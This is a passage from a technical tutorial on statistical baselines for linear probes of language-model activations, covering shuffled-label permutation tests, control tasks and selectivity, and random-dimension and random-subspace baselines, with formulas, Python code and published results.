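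Repeating the selection in each shuffle matters even more. As calculated earlier, if she chose the 64 dimensions using all 400 pairs, a probe would score about 68% on pure noise. If she keeps those dimensions and shuffles the labels only for the final fit, the shuffled runs score about 50%, and her 68% looks like overwhelming evidence. If each shuffle also repeats the selection, the shuffled runs score about 68% too, and $p$ is not small. This corrects the p-value, but her score is still inflated, so she still has to move the selection inside the folds.

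Varoquaux notes that permutation testing gives good statistical control of prediction accuracy. A Google Scholar search suggested that only about 15% of papers on decoding brain scans used it.

A small p-value can come from a small difference. With 800 independent predictions, an accuracy of 55% gives a $p$ of about 0.002. The difference can also be trivial. If every corrupted prompt contains "Alice", a probe that detects only that name passes the test easily, because shuffling removes the link between the name and the label. A small $p$ for one slice also doesn't show whether random slices would do just as well.

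### Correcting for a search over layers

With 50 pairs and no signal, the standard error of a probe's accuracy is about 5 percentage points if the 100 predictions are independent. A probe on a single layer then scores above 58% about 5% of the time. With 32 independent layers, there is an 81% chance that at least one exceeds 58%, and the best layer averages about 60%.

Varoquaux shows that searching over analysis pipelines and sessions can produce above-chance accuracy on real brain scans, even when the expected accuracy is 50%. The scans came from a person looking at faces and places, and Varoquaux set the expected accuracy by reversing the labels in every other session. Almost 50 standard pipelines, which differed in classifier, feature selection and smoothing, scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. The best result was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. Both the choice of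 sessions and the choice of pipeline contributed to this range.

The shuffled-label test can account for the search over the layers. In each shuffle, the researcher uses the same swaps for every layer, scores all the layers and keeps only the highest score. She then compares her best real score with these maxima. In the code below, `cv_auroc` is the cross-validation loop given earlier, and `layers` is a list with one array of activations per layer.

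```python
def best_layer(labels):
    return max(cv_auroc(X, labels, pair) for X in layers)

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
observed = best_layer(y)
null = []
for _ in range(999):
    flip = rng.integers(0, 2, size=pair.max() + 1)   # one coin per pair
    null.append(best_layer(np.where(flip[pair] == 1, 1 - y, y)))

p = (1 + np.sum(np.array(null) >= observed)) / (1 + len(null))
```

For 32 independent layers, the best layer has to reach a higher accuracy than a single layer would to be significant at the 5% level:

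| Pairs | One layer chosen in advance | Best of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 65% |
| 400 | 53% | 55% |

Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream. A threshold based on the maxima reflects this dependence. If all 32 layers held nearly the same information, the threshold would be almost as low as the threshold for one layer. Dividing the significance level by 32 (the Bonferroni correction) doesn't adjust for the dependence, so it would make the test too strict.

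The researcher can also compare every layer's score with the same set of maxima to see which layers pass. If she also searched over token positions or slices, she has to repeat that search for each shuffle. Twelve layers with the full grid for $C$ would take about six hours on one processor, so she may want a smaller grid, but then she has to use it for the real labels too.

### Control tasks and selectivity

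Researchers also use random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict the part of speech of each word in newspaper text. For comparison, they built a control task that assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag every time the word appeared. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can do well only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

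They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network is much better at memorising arbitrary tags, so the network's accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in a general way. The networks also often mislabelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, a mistake linear probes made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name.

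Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that the control task is unlike real language, since "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. The best model for the task is a pure memoriser that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts and got 74.48% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that success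 on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the activations contain the word's identity, which is all that the control task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how few bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, even if its final accuracy is high.

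### When a control task can only give chance

A control task measures memorisation only if the test data contain items that the probe saw in training. In Hewitt and Liang's design, the highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus any correct guesses on the rest. Barez and colleagues describe the method as giving random labels to inputs but do not mention this condition.

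In the running example, every prompt is different and whole pairs stay in one fold. If the researcher randomly shuffles the labels within each pair, nothing in the training data predicts the labels in the test fold, so the expected accuracy is 50% for any probe, even one that has memorised all 640 training activations. Selectivity is therefore the accuracy on the real labels minus 50 points, plus noise, and the shuffled scores don't measure the probe's capacity. They are still useful for the p-value, and an average clearly different from 50% reveals leakage.

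Zhang and colleagues ran a control of this kind by giving each of their 191 questions a fixed random letter from A to D and repeating the 5-fold cross-validation. Their probes had high selectivity on the state that produces the answer, which they took as evidence that the result isn't an artefact of the probe. But no question appears in both training and test data, so even a very flexible probe should get only about 25% on the control. The probes' accuracy on held-out questions is good evidence even without the control.

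A control task would be informative at the corrupted token if the clean and corrupted names came from two separate lists of 50, because a probe on the embeddings could memorise the lists. The researcher could give each of the 100 names a random label and train a second probe on those labels. Almost every name in a test fold would also occur in the training folds, so both probes would score nearly 100%. Selectivity, the difference between their accuracies, would then be close to zero, indicating that memorising names is enough to explain the result.

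In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use selectivity on recurring items to measure how well a linear probe can decode a property. They tracked it for 12 properties of text at 19 stages of training in two small language models. They gave each distinct word, or each two- or three-token sequence for some properties, one fixed random control label. A gain in selectivity during training therefore can't come only from the model making words easier to tell apart.

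### Two uses from 2026

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used shuffled labels to catch six false positives. The study covered 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an object's colour, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding a vector to a model's activations often made it do the task, even when a standard method couldn't read the answer from those activations. Nadaf then trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the activations, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the network's ten best guesses. Nadaf also trained a control network on the same activations, but with the answers shuffled among the inputs.

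For object colours, the network scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on the six models, while the control scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are only a few common colours, so ten guesses usually include the right one without any information about the object. Nadaf required the network's score to exceed the control's by at least 0.05, and none of the six results met this requirement.

This control measured the chance level rather than memorisation, because the training and test data had no inputs in common. The chance level is hard to work out in advance when some answers are much more common than others, but it is already known when there are equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts.

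Some of the results that passed need error bars. For country capitals in one Mistral model, the network scored 0.118, which was 0.11 above the control. Nadaf held out a fifth of the 90 countries, so that gap is about two countries out of 18. For finding a word's first letter in a Gemma model, the network scored 0.912 and the control scored 0.346, a gap too large for a small test set to explain.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, shuffled labels in a way that preserves a known confounder. They had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters reason step by step through 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They then copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. Linear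 probes predicted these labels with an average AUROC of 0.84 for one model and 0.80 for the other. Cross-validation kept all activations from the same question in one fold.

Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, separately in each fold. This preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed there. Probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged 0.55 and 0.53, so position alone explains little of the original scores. The real probe beat this control in all 50 combinations of model and task. The narrowest margin was 0.04, on a task where the real probe scored only 0.52, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

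Two activations at the same position come from different questions, and some questions are easier than others. A probe could therefore beat this shuffled-label control by detecting easy questions, even if it couldn't tell recovering activations from failed ones within a question. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this, but it would no longer keep position fixed.

The same idea applies to Garg and Beck's probes for predicting failure, which averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on prompts with very different corruption rates. If they shuffled the failure labels only among prompts with the same corruption rate and retrained the probes, the new AUROC would show how much of the 0.78 comes from the corruption rate alone.

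## Building a random-dimension baseline

In the running example, a probe on the researcher's 64 dimensions reaches 67% accuracy, almost ten standard errors above chance. A random-dimension baseline shows whether that beats the accuracy from a typical set of 64 dimensions. She trains the same kind of probe on many random sets of that size and checks where her original probe's accuracy falls among theirs.

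There are several ways to build the comparison, and they test different things:

| Comparison | Construction | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random coordinates | Pick 64 of the 768 dimensions | Whether these dimensions do better than most sets of 64 |
| Random subspace | Project the activations onto 64 random orthogonal directions | Whether the slice does better than a random mixture of all dimensions |
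| Untrained random direction | Score each activation by its product with one random vector | Whether the score is better than a blind guess at $w$ |
| Matched draws | Draw at random, but copy the slice's layers, variances or covariance | Whether the matched property explains the slice's score |
| Top principal components | Use the 64 directions along which activations vary most | Whether the slice does better than a good summary made without labels |
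| Remaining dimensions | Train on the 704 dimensions outside the slice | Whether the difference is also readable elsewhere |

### The expected score of a random slice

A simple model gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose that the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the class means are a distance $D$ apart. Along the line through the two means, the clean activations centre on 0 and the corrupted ones on $D$. The best cut-off is halfway between them. An activation from either class falls on the correct side with probability

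$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. For $D = 3$ this is 93%.

A slice keeps only part of that distance. $D^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the class means over all $d$ dimensions. A random set of $k$ dimensions includes each term with probability $k/d$, so on average it keeps a share $k/d$ of $D^2$. The separation within the slice is therefore about

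$$D_k = D\sqrt{k/d}$$

and the best accuracy is about $\Phi(D_k/2)$. With 64 of 768 dimensions, $D = 3$ shrinks to 0.87, which gives 67%. The same model gives an AUROC of $\Phi(D_k/\sqrt{2})$, or 73%.

A trained probe does somewhat worse because it has to estimate the class means. With $n$ training examples, a difference-of-means probe estimates each mean from $n/2$ of them. Each entry of its weight vector then has a noise variance of $2/n + 2/n = 4/n$. Over $k$ dimensions, this noise adds about $4k/n$ to the squared length of $w$, but on average it adds nothing to the overlap between $w$ and the true difference. The accuracy becomes roughly

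$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D_k^2}{2\sqrt{D_k^2 + 4k/n}}\right)$$

The table gives both figures for $D = 3$, and the best possible accuracy for a much larger difference:

| Random dimensions | $D = 3$, best possible | $D = 3$, trained on 640 examples | $D = 8$, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59% | 57% | 72% |
| 64 | 67% | 64% | 88% |
| 256 | 81% | 76% | 99% |
| 768 | 93% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

If $D$ is 3, a typical slice of 64 dimensions scores about 64%, so the researcher's 67% is only slightly better. If $D$ is 8, a slice that scores 85% is worse than most.

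Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, prove a more general version of the formula with $n$, as a bound on the error when there are far more dimensions than examples. A classifier may estimate every entry of the class means well, but the small errors add up over thousands of entries, which they call noise accumulation. Their result applies to classifiers that compare an activation with the two class means. It doesn't cover logistic regression, but logistic regression with a strong penalty behaves like a difference of means, so the formula should still be a reasonable guide for it under this simple model.

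The formula also treats the 640 activations as independent, although they come in pairs. If the two activations in a pair have similar noise, much of it cancels when the probe subtracts one class mean from the other. At a within-pair correlation of 0.8, the term $4k/n$ shrinks to a fifth of its original value, and the expected accuracies rise to about 66% for 64 dimensions and 92% for all 768.

Because of noise accumulation, a probe trained on a slice can outscore one trained on the full vector. Suppose the whole difference of $D = 3$ lies in the researcher's 64 dimensions. A probe trained on them would reach about 93%, against 89% for the full vector, because the other 704 dimensions add only estimation noise. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) makes the same point about classifiers in general, that a few informative features can do much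 better than all the features together.

### Random coordinates and random subspaces

To draw a random subspace, the researcher fills a 768 × 64 matrix with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, makes its columns orthonormal and multiplies the activations by the resulting matrix. Each of the 64 new dimensions is a weighted sum of all 768 original dimensions.

The share of $D^2$ that a random subspace captures varies little from draw to draw. Only the angle between the subspace and the true difference matters, so we can hold the subspace fixed and let the difference point in a random direction instead. A vector $g$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers points in a random direction. Its share in the first $k$ dimensions is

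$$\frac{g_1^2 + \dots + g_k^2}{g_1^2 + \dots + g_d^2} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac{k}{2}, \frac{d-k}{2}\right)$$

This distribution has mean $k/d$ and variance $2\,\frac{k}{d}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)/(d+2)$. For 64 of 768 dimensions, the mean is 0.083 and the standard deviation is 0.014. About 95% of random subspaces capture between 5.8% and 11.3% of $D^2$. With $D = 3$, the best possible accuracy in these subspaces ranges from roughly 64% to 69%.

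This holds wherever the difference lies, because a random subspace has no preferred axes. Random coordinates do have preferred axes, and their scores depend heavily on how many coordinates share the difference. With $D = 3$ and no estimation error, the model gives:

| Where the difference lies | Random subspaces of 64 dimensions | 64 random coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in all 768 coordinates | 64% to 69% | 67% for every slice |
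| Equally in 10 coordinates | 64% to 69% | Average 62%; 42% of slices are at chance, and 4% score 79% or more |
| In one coordinate | 64% to 69% | Average 54%; 92% of slices are at chance, and 8% score 93% |

If a single coordinate carries all the information that separates clean from corrupted inputs, and the researcher's slice contains it, her probe scores 93% while most random slices score 50%. But one random slice in twelve also contains that coordinate and scores just as well, so her slice can't rank convincingly above the 92nd percentile. This comparison is too coarse, and she would learn more from slices of four or eight dimensions. The same slice would rank near the top if she compared it with random subspaces instead.

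The baseline should therefore be of the same kind as the candidate. She should compare a set of coordinates, such as MLP neurons, with random coordinates, and a subspace found by an algorithm with random subspaces. Coordinates of the residual stream are a borderline case because those axes are fairly arbitrary, so it is worth running both baselines. The choice can matter. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on image-recognition networks and found that randomly picked neurons did clearly better than random projections with the same number of dimensions.

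If the 64 dimensions are the output of one attention head, the natural alternatives are the other eleven heads in the layer. A random set of 64 dimensions from the concatenated outputs takes about five from each head, which breaks up any structure within a head. But with only eleven alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, so the researcher should report comparisons with both the other heads and random sets.

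### An untrained random direction

A baseline that needs less compute is to draw one random vector $r$ and use $r \cdot x$ as the score, with no training. This is far too weak a baseline for judging a trained probe.

A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any fixed direction, which is 0.036 for $d = 768$. With $D = 3$, the class means are only about 0.11 standard deviations apart along $r$. The vector is equally likely to point the right way or the wrong way, so its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Choosing the sign from the training data raises the average to only 52%. Fan and Fan prove that when observations are projected onto a random direction, the error rate of such a classifier tends to 50% as $d$ grows, provided that $D^2$ grows more slowly than $d$.

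A probe trained on 64 random dimensions can find the best direction within them. Its separation of $D\sqrt{64/768}$ is $\sqrt{64} = 8$ times that of a typical random direction. If the researcher compares her 67% with the 50% of an untrained direction, the 17-point gap combines the effect of training with any advantage of her slice. In this model, training alone could account for nearly all of the gap.

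Random directions are more common as controls for steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) adds a vector to a model's activations to change the language of its output, and its controls are random 2,048-dimensional vectors of the same length. These are nearly orthogonal to the language direction, so they suit a test of whether adding any vector of that length would have the same effect. Steering controls also need more than one random direction. The single one used in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths, and the paper warns that one direction doesn't characterise arbitrary directions.

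### Matching the draws to the slice

A slice may score well because of a general property, such as coming from a good layer. Matched draws have the same property but are otherwise random.

*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) matched its random baseline to the chosen neurons by layer. The paper ranked MLP neurons across all layers of three language models by how well each separated prompts that led to true answers from prompts that led to false ones. The highest-ranked neurons came mostly from the upper layers. A random draw from the whole model would have contained more neurons from lower layers, which carried less useful signal, and the chosen set might have done better for that reason alone. For each of seven sizes from 4 to 256 neurons, the paper therefore drew 250 random sets with exactly as many neurons from each layer as the chosen set, and trained the same linear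 classifier on all of them. In the running example, the whole slice comes from one layer, so drawing from that layer is enough.

The random dimensions should also match the slice in variance. The researcher can sort the 768 dimensions by standard deviation, cut the list into eight groups of 96 and randomly draw as many dimensions from each group as her slice has there. She should use the variance within each class, because the total variance includes the difference between the classes, and matching on it would partly match the signal itself. In a dimension with a within-class variance of 1 and class means 3 apart, the total variance is 3.25. Very narrow groups are also a problem, because a random draw from them can include many of the slice's own dimensions. If 30 of her dimensions fall in one group of 96, a random draw of 30 from that group will contain about nine of them.

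Matching for variance matters most if the probe doesn't standardise its inputs, because the L2 penalty then favours high-variance dimensions. Derogar Odolou and colleagues did not scale the inputs to their linear probes, but they did include a related control. Their low comparison used the lowest-ranked neurons, which might just be neurons that hardly vary, so they also built a set from neurons in the upper half by variation and the lower half by rank. Both sets are useful for checking the ranking, but neither is a random baseline, because the ranking uses the labels. Neurons picked for their small difference between the classes should be easy to beat.

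To match the covariance, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built random directions out of real activations:

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i h_i$$

Here each $h_i$ is a training activation minus the average activation, and each $\epsilon_i$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The covariance of $r$ equals the sample covariance of the activations, so $r$ tends to point in directions along which the activations vary. An ordinary random vector weights all directions equally, including those the model hardly uses. Gao and colleagues needed single vectors, which they rescaled to the length of the steering vectors they were testing.

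For a probe, the researcher draws 64 such vectors and makes them orthonormal. She should subtract each class's average from its activations so that the difference between the classes doesn't affect the draws. If a few directions hold most of the variance, nearly every set of 64 draws will include them. The baseline will then be close to the top principal components, and will probably be harder for her slice to beat than ordinary random subspaces.

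### Principal components and the remaining dimensions

The top 64 principal components capture as much variance as any 64 directions can. A probe trained on them gives only one score, so it can't provide a percentile. It shows how well a probe of this size can do on directions chosen for their variance, without using the labels. If the researcher's slice beats the random slices but loses to the components, it is better than most arbitrary slices, but she has no reason to call it the best place to read the difference between clean and corrupted inputs. The components can also score badly if that difference lies in directions with little variance. Nanda and colleagues added the bottom $k$ components, the directions of least variance, as a sanity check.

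Training on the 704 dimensions outside the slice instead tests whether the difference is readable only from the slice. A high score does not rule out that the slice is somewhat better than average. If the difference lies equally in all dimensions and $D = 3$, removing any 64 of them lowers the best accuracy only from 93.3% to 92.5%, and removing a somewhat better slice would lower it only slightly more. If accuracy falls to 50%, the remaining dimensions hold nothing that a linear probe can use. To judge a drop in between, she can compare it with the drops from removing random sets of 64 dimensions.

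### Where the formula fails

Real activations don't vary equally in all directions. The plain distance $D$ then has to give way to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between the class means relative to the noise. For a slice $S$,

$$\Delta_S^2 = \delta_S^{\top}\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\,\delta_S$$

where $\delta_S$ is the difference between the class means in the slice and $\Sigma_S$ is the within-class covariance matrix of its dimensions. For a subspace whose basis vectors form the columns of a matrix $Q$, replace $\delta_S$ with $Q^{\top}\delta$ and $\Sigma_S$ with $Q^{\top}\Sigma Q$. If both classes are normal with the same covariance, the best accuracy is $\Phi(\Delta_S/2)$, and the LDA direction achieves it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, build their probes on this fact.

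When the covariance matrix has no inverse, as is the case for the full vector here, Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple of the identity matrix to it. They set the multiple relative to the average variance per dimension, which was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A fixed constant that barely changes the Gemma matrix could dominate the LLaMA one.

Scores should come from held-out pairs, even though the inverse exists in 64 dimensions and $\Delta_S$ can be estimated directly. The direct estimate is too high on average, because it counts chance differences between the class means as distance. With a true $\Delta_S^2$ of 0.75 and 640 independent examples, the average estimate of $\Delta_S^2$ is about 1.28, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71% when the best possible is 67%. The formula is still useful for understanding what to expect.

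If the dimensions have unequal variances but no correlations, $\Delta^2$ is the sum of $(\delta_i/\sigma_i)^2$ over the dimensions, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of dimension $i$ within a class. Random coordinates still keep a share $k/d$ of $\Delta^2$ on average, but random subspaces are more sensitive to unequal variances. Suppose one of the 768 dimensions carries no signal and has a standard deviation of 100, while all others have 1. Every random direction picks up some of that dimension's noise. A probe that can learn to cancel this noise loses very little and could still reach 67% for $D = 3$. A difference-of-means probe on the raw projections can't cancel it and averages about 58%. A slice of ordinary coordinates would seem to beat this baseline even if there were nothing special about it. Standardising the 768 dimensions before the projection, and not only after it, removes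 the problem.

Correlations between dimensions can move the baseline above or below the formula's value. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probe needed the second dimension to cancel noise in the first. If a probe can read the difference only from two particular coordinates together, a random slice of 64 contains both just 0.7% of the time, so most random slices score far below the formula. Redundancy can raise the baseline instead. If all activations lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 768, then 64 random coordinates will generally determine the whole vector, and a random slice could do as well as all 768 dimensions (93% instead of 67%). Real layers may contain some of both, so the researcher has to run the random slices rather than rely on the formula.

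### The full procedure

1. The researcher fixes the slice, the layer and the token position, using evidence that doesn't come from these 400 pairs.
2. She divides the pairs into five outer folds and saves the division. Every slice uses the same outer and inner folds.
3. She scores her slice by cross-validation, choosing $C$ inside each training fold.
4. She draws 64 of the 768 dimensions at random and scores them in exactly the same way, with the same standardisation, the same grid for $C$ and the same measure.
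5. She repeats step 4 at least 100 times, and preferably 1,000.
6. She reports her slice's score, the average and range of the random scores, and the percentile of her slice among them.
7. She adds the full vector, the top 64 principal components and the remaining 704 dimensions for comparison.

In the code below, `cv_auroc` is the cross-validation loop given earlier, without the step that selects dimensions.

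```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
d, k, B = X.shape[1], len(dims), 1000
Z = X / X.std(axis=0)            # scale before projecting; uses no labels

def random_coordinates():
    return X[:, rng.choice(d, size=k, replace=False)]

def random_subspace():
    Q, _ = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((d, k)))
    return Z @ Q

observed = cv_auroc(X[:, dims], y, pair)
null = np.array([cv_auroc(random_coordinates(), y, pair)
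                 for _ in range(B)])

percentile = 100 * np.mean(null < observed)
p = (1 + np.sum(null >= observed)) / (1 + B)
```

The p-value has the same form as in the shuffled-label test, but its meaning is different because every run uses the real labels and only the dimensions change. If the researcher's slice were also a random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the random slices.

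Suppose that 1,000 random slices average 64% and 73 of them score 67% or more. Then $p = 74/1{,}001 \approx 0.07$, and her slice is at about the 93rd percentile. This is only weak evidence that her slice is special, although the same 67% was overwhelming evidence that clean and corrupted prompts differ.

A hundred random draws are enough to tell a typical slice from an outstanding one, but near the 95th percentile the estimated percentile has a standard error of about 2 points with 100 draws and 0.7 with 1,000. Nanda and colleagues used five draws for each size, which is enough for an average curve but cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

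Random slices will usually overlap with the candidate, sharing about five dimensions on average when each has 64 of the 768. This overlap is appropriate if the candidate is being compared with any slice of that size. To compare it only with slices that share none of its dimensions, the researcher would draw from the other 704. For subspaces, the equivalent is to orthogonalise the random basis against the candidate, as Chlon, Khamis and colleagues did for a patching control in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025).

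If she tried several slices and kept the best, she should compare its score with the best score in each of many groups of random slices, with as many slices in each group as she tried. In the example, random scores have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, partly from real differences between slices and partly from the limited test data. The best of twelve random slices would then average about 67%, so if she picked her slice as the best of twelve, its score of 67% is ordinary.

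If a procedure selects a new slice inside every training fold, its baseline needs to draw a new random slice in each fold too, as Derogar Odolou and colleagues did with random neurons. The average score over five different random slices varies less than the score of one slice used in all five folds, so mixing the two designs would distort the percentile.

The percentile describes this slice on these 400 pairs, so the researcher can use the bootstrap over pairs described earlier to see how much the result depends on the choice of pairs. In each draw, she scores her slice and perhaps 20 random ones on the same resampled pairs, then records the difference between her slice's score and the random slices' average. The spread of these differences shows whether her slice's advantage would be likely to hold on a new set of prompts.

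### Curves over slice size

Comparing slices at only one size can miss an advantage that is obvious at another. If $D$ were 20, random slices of 64 dimensions would score 99.8%, so no slice could do noticeably better. Random slices of four dimensions would score about 76%, so a good slice could score much higher.

The researcher should therefore repeat the random draws for a range of sizes, say 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 512, and plot the average score with a band that covers the middle 95% of draws. The last point on the curve is the full vector's score. To draw a second curve for her own dimensions, she needs to rank them on separate data so that she can take the top 4, the top 8 and so on. Without a ranking, she can plot them only as a single point. Derogar Odolou and colleagues ranked their neurons on one dataset and trained the probes on others.

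The random curve can still be used to convert a slice's accuracy into an equivalent number of random dimensions. In the model with $D = 3$ and 640 training examples, a 64-dimension slice that scored 76% would do as well as about 256 random dimensions. This is often easier to interpret than saying the slice beat 64 random dimensions by 12 percentage points, because a gap of that size means something different near 60% than near 95%.

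Nanda and colleagues reduce the whole curve to one number, diffused redundancy, which is the fraction of neurons a researcher can discard at random while keeping a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy, such as 90%. In the same model, the full vector scores 89%, and about 366 random dimensions reach 90% of that, so the diffused redundancy is 0.52. Nanda and colleagues worked with 10 to 102 classes, where guessing scores 10% or less. In a clean-versus-corrupted probe with two equally common classes, guessing scores 50%, which is already 56% of the full vector's score in this example, so it is better to take the share of the accuracy above 50%.

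## How random dimensions have scored in published studies

In published experiments, probes on random dimensions have often scored far above chance, and large random sets have sometimes beaten dimensions that researchers chose for their link to the label. Most of these probes predict something other than corruption, such as whether an answer will be true, so a researcher can't use their scores as a baseline for her own prompts. The scores are more useful for learning what makes a random baseline strong or weak.

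### Chosen neurons against random neurons

Derogar Odolou and colleagues ranked MLP neurons on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts, and compared the chosen neurons with 250 layer-matched random sets at each of seven sizes. The models were versions of Mistral, Qwen and Llama with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes read the last token of the full prompt, which the model's chat template adds after the question, and predicted whether the model would answer truthfully or make something up. The researchers trained and tested the probes on TriviaQA, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows when the chosen neurons beat the average random set of the same size.

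| Model | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | At every size from 4 to 256 | Up to 64 neurons |
| Llama | At every size from 4 to 256 | Up to 128 neurons, by a little |
| Qwen | At every size from 4 to 256 | Never |

On TriviaQA, chosen neurons had the largest lead over random ones in the smallest sets, and the lead shrank as the sets grew. Derogar Odolou and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is spread over many neurons, so a large enough random set picks up part of it. They cite a similar result by Vankadaru and colleagues for medical questions, where a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. Still, on TriviaQA, a linear probe on 16 chosen neurons did better than one on the whole residual stream after the last layer.

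About half of the random sets score above the random average, so beating that average is a fairly weak result. The paper gives the average and standard deviation of the 250 draws but no percentiles, although 250 draws are enough to compute a p-value as small as 1/251. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the chosen sets mostly scored within one standard deviation of the random average.

On CounterFact itself, the chosen neurons lost. Here each set had as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which is a few thousand but less than 1% of the model's MLP neurons. The scores are AUROC from 3-fold cross-validation, with the neurons chosen inside each training fold:

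| Probe input | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-ranked neurons that vary a lot | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Residual stream after the last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The random scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002 to 0.005 across draws, so the chosen sets were clearly worse than a typical random set. Set size may not be the only reason, because the baseline changed too. These random neurons came from all layers, while most of the chosen ones came from the upper layers. In a separate test on the other two datasets, restricting the choice to the first half or three quarters of the layers gave the best score in five of six cases, so the random sets may have gained from including more neurons from the middle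 layers. The chosen neurons may also duplicate one another, as Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect neurons in the later layers do. Testing random sets of this size, matched by layer to the chosen neurons, would help to separate these explanations.

The lowest-ranked neurons show that a few thousand neurons don't automatically score well. Low variance may partly explain their low scores, because the inputs were unscaled. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the low-ranked neurons that do vary scored only about 0.6.

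### Redundant neurons and dedicated neurons

The most systematic test of whether random neurons can replace a whole layer comes from image recognition. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the 2,048-neuron last hidden layer of ResNet50. A probe that used a random 20% of those neurons to sort small photographs into ten classes came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy.

They then compared random neurons with the same number of top principal components. Below about 20% of the layer, random neurons did worse than the components. Above that, the two performed similarly. Their explanation is that a large enough random set of $k$ neurons captures roughly as much of the variation in the data as any $k$ dimensions can. Consistent with this, two random sets, each containing 20% of the neurons, had a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

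Redundancy depended on the task and the width of the layer. ResNet50 could lose 90% of these neurons and keep 90% of its accuracy on the ten-class photographs, but it could lose only 20% when classifying 102 kinds of flower. When Nanda and colleagues used a version with just eight neurons in that layer, it needed nearly all of them. Telling clean from corrupted prompts is a two-class task, so random dimensions might do well on it, but this is a guess based on results from image networks.

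Random projections did worse than random neurons. Nanda and colleagues conclude that it is important to stay within the dimensions the network has learned, but this mostly restates the result. Unequal variance among the neurons is a possible cause, as in the earlier example of one very noisy dimension. Standardising the neurons before projecting would test this.

Results on language models suggest that small random sets should fail when a feature is concentrated in a few neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on at most $k$ MLP neurons, varying $k$ to measure how concentrated each feature was. They covered more than 100 features of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many neurons responded to a large number of unrelated word sequences, and the models represented a phrase like "social security"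 through a combination of such neurons. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one broader feature, such as whether the text is Python code.

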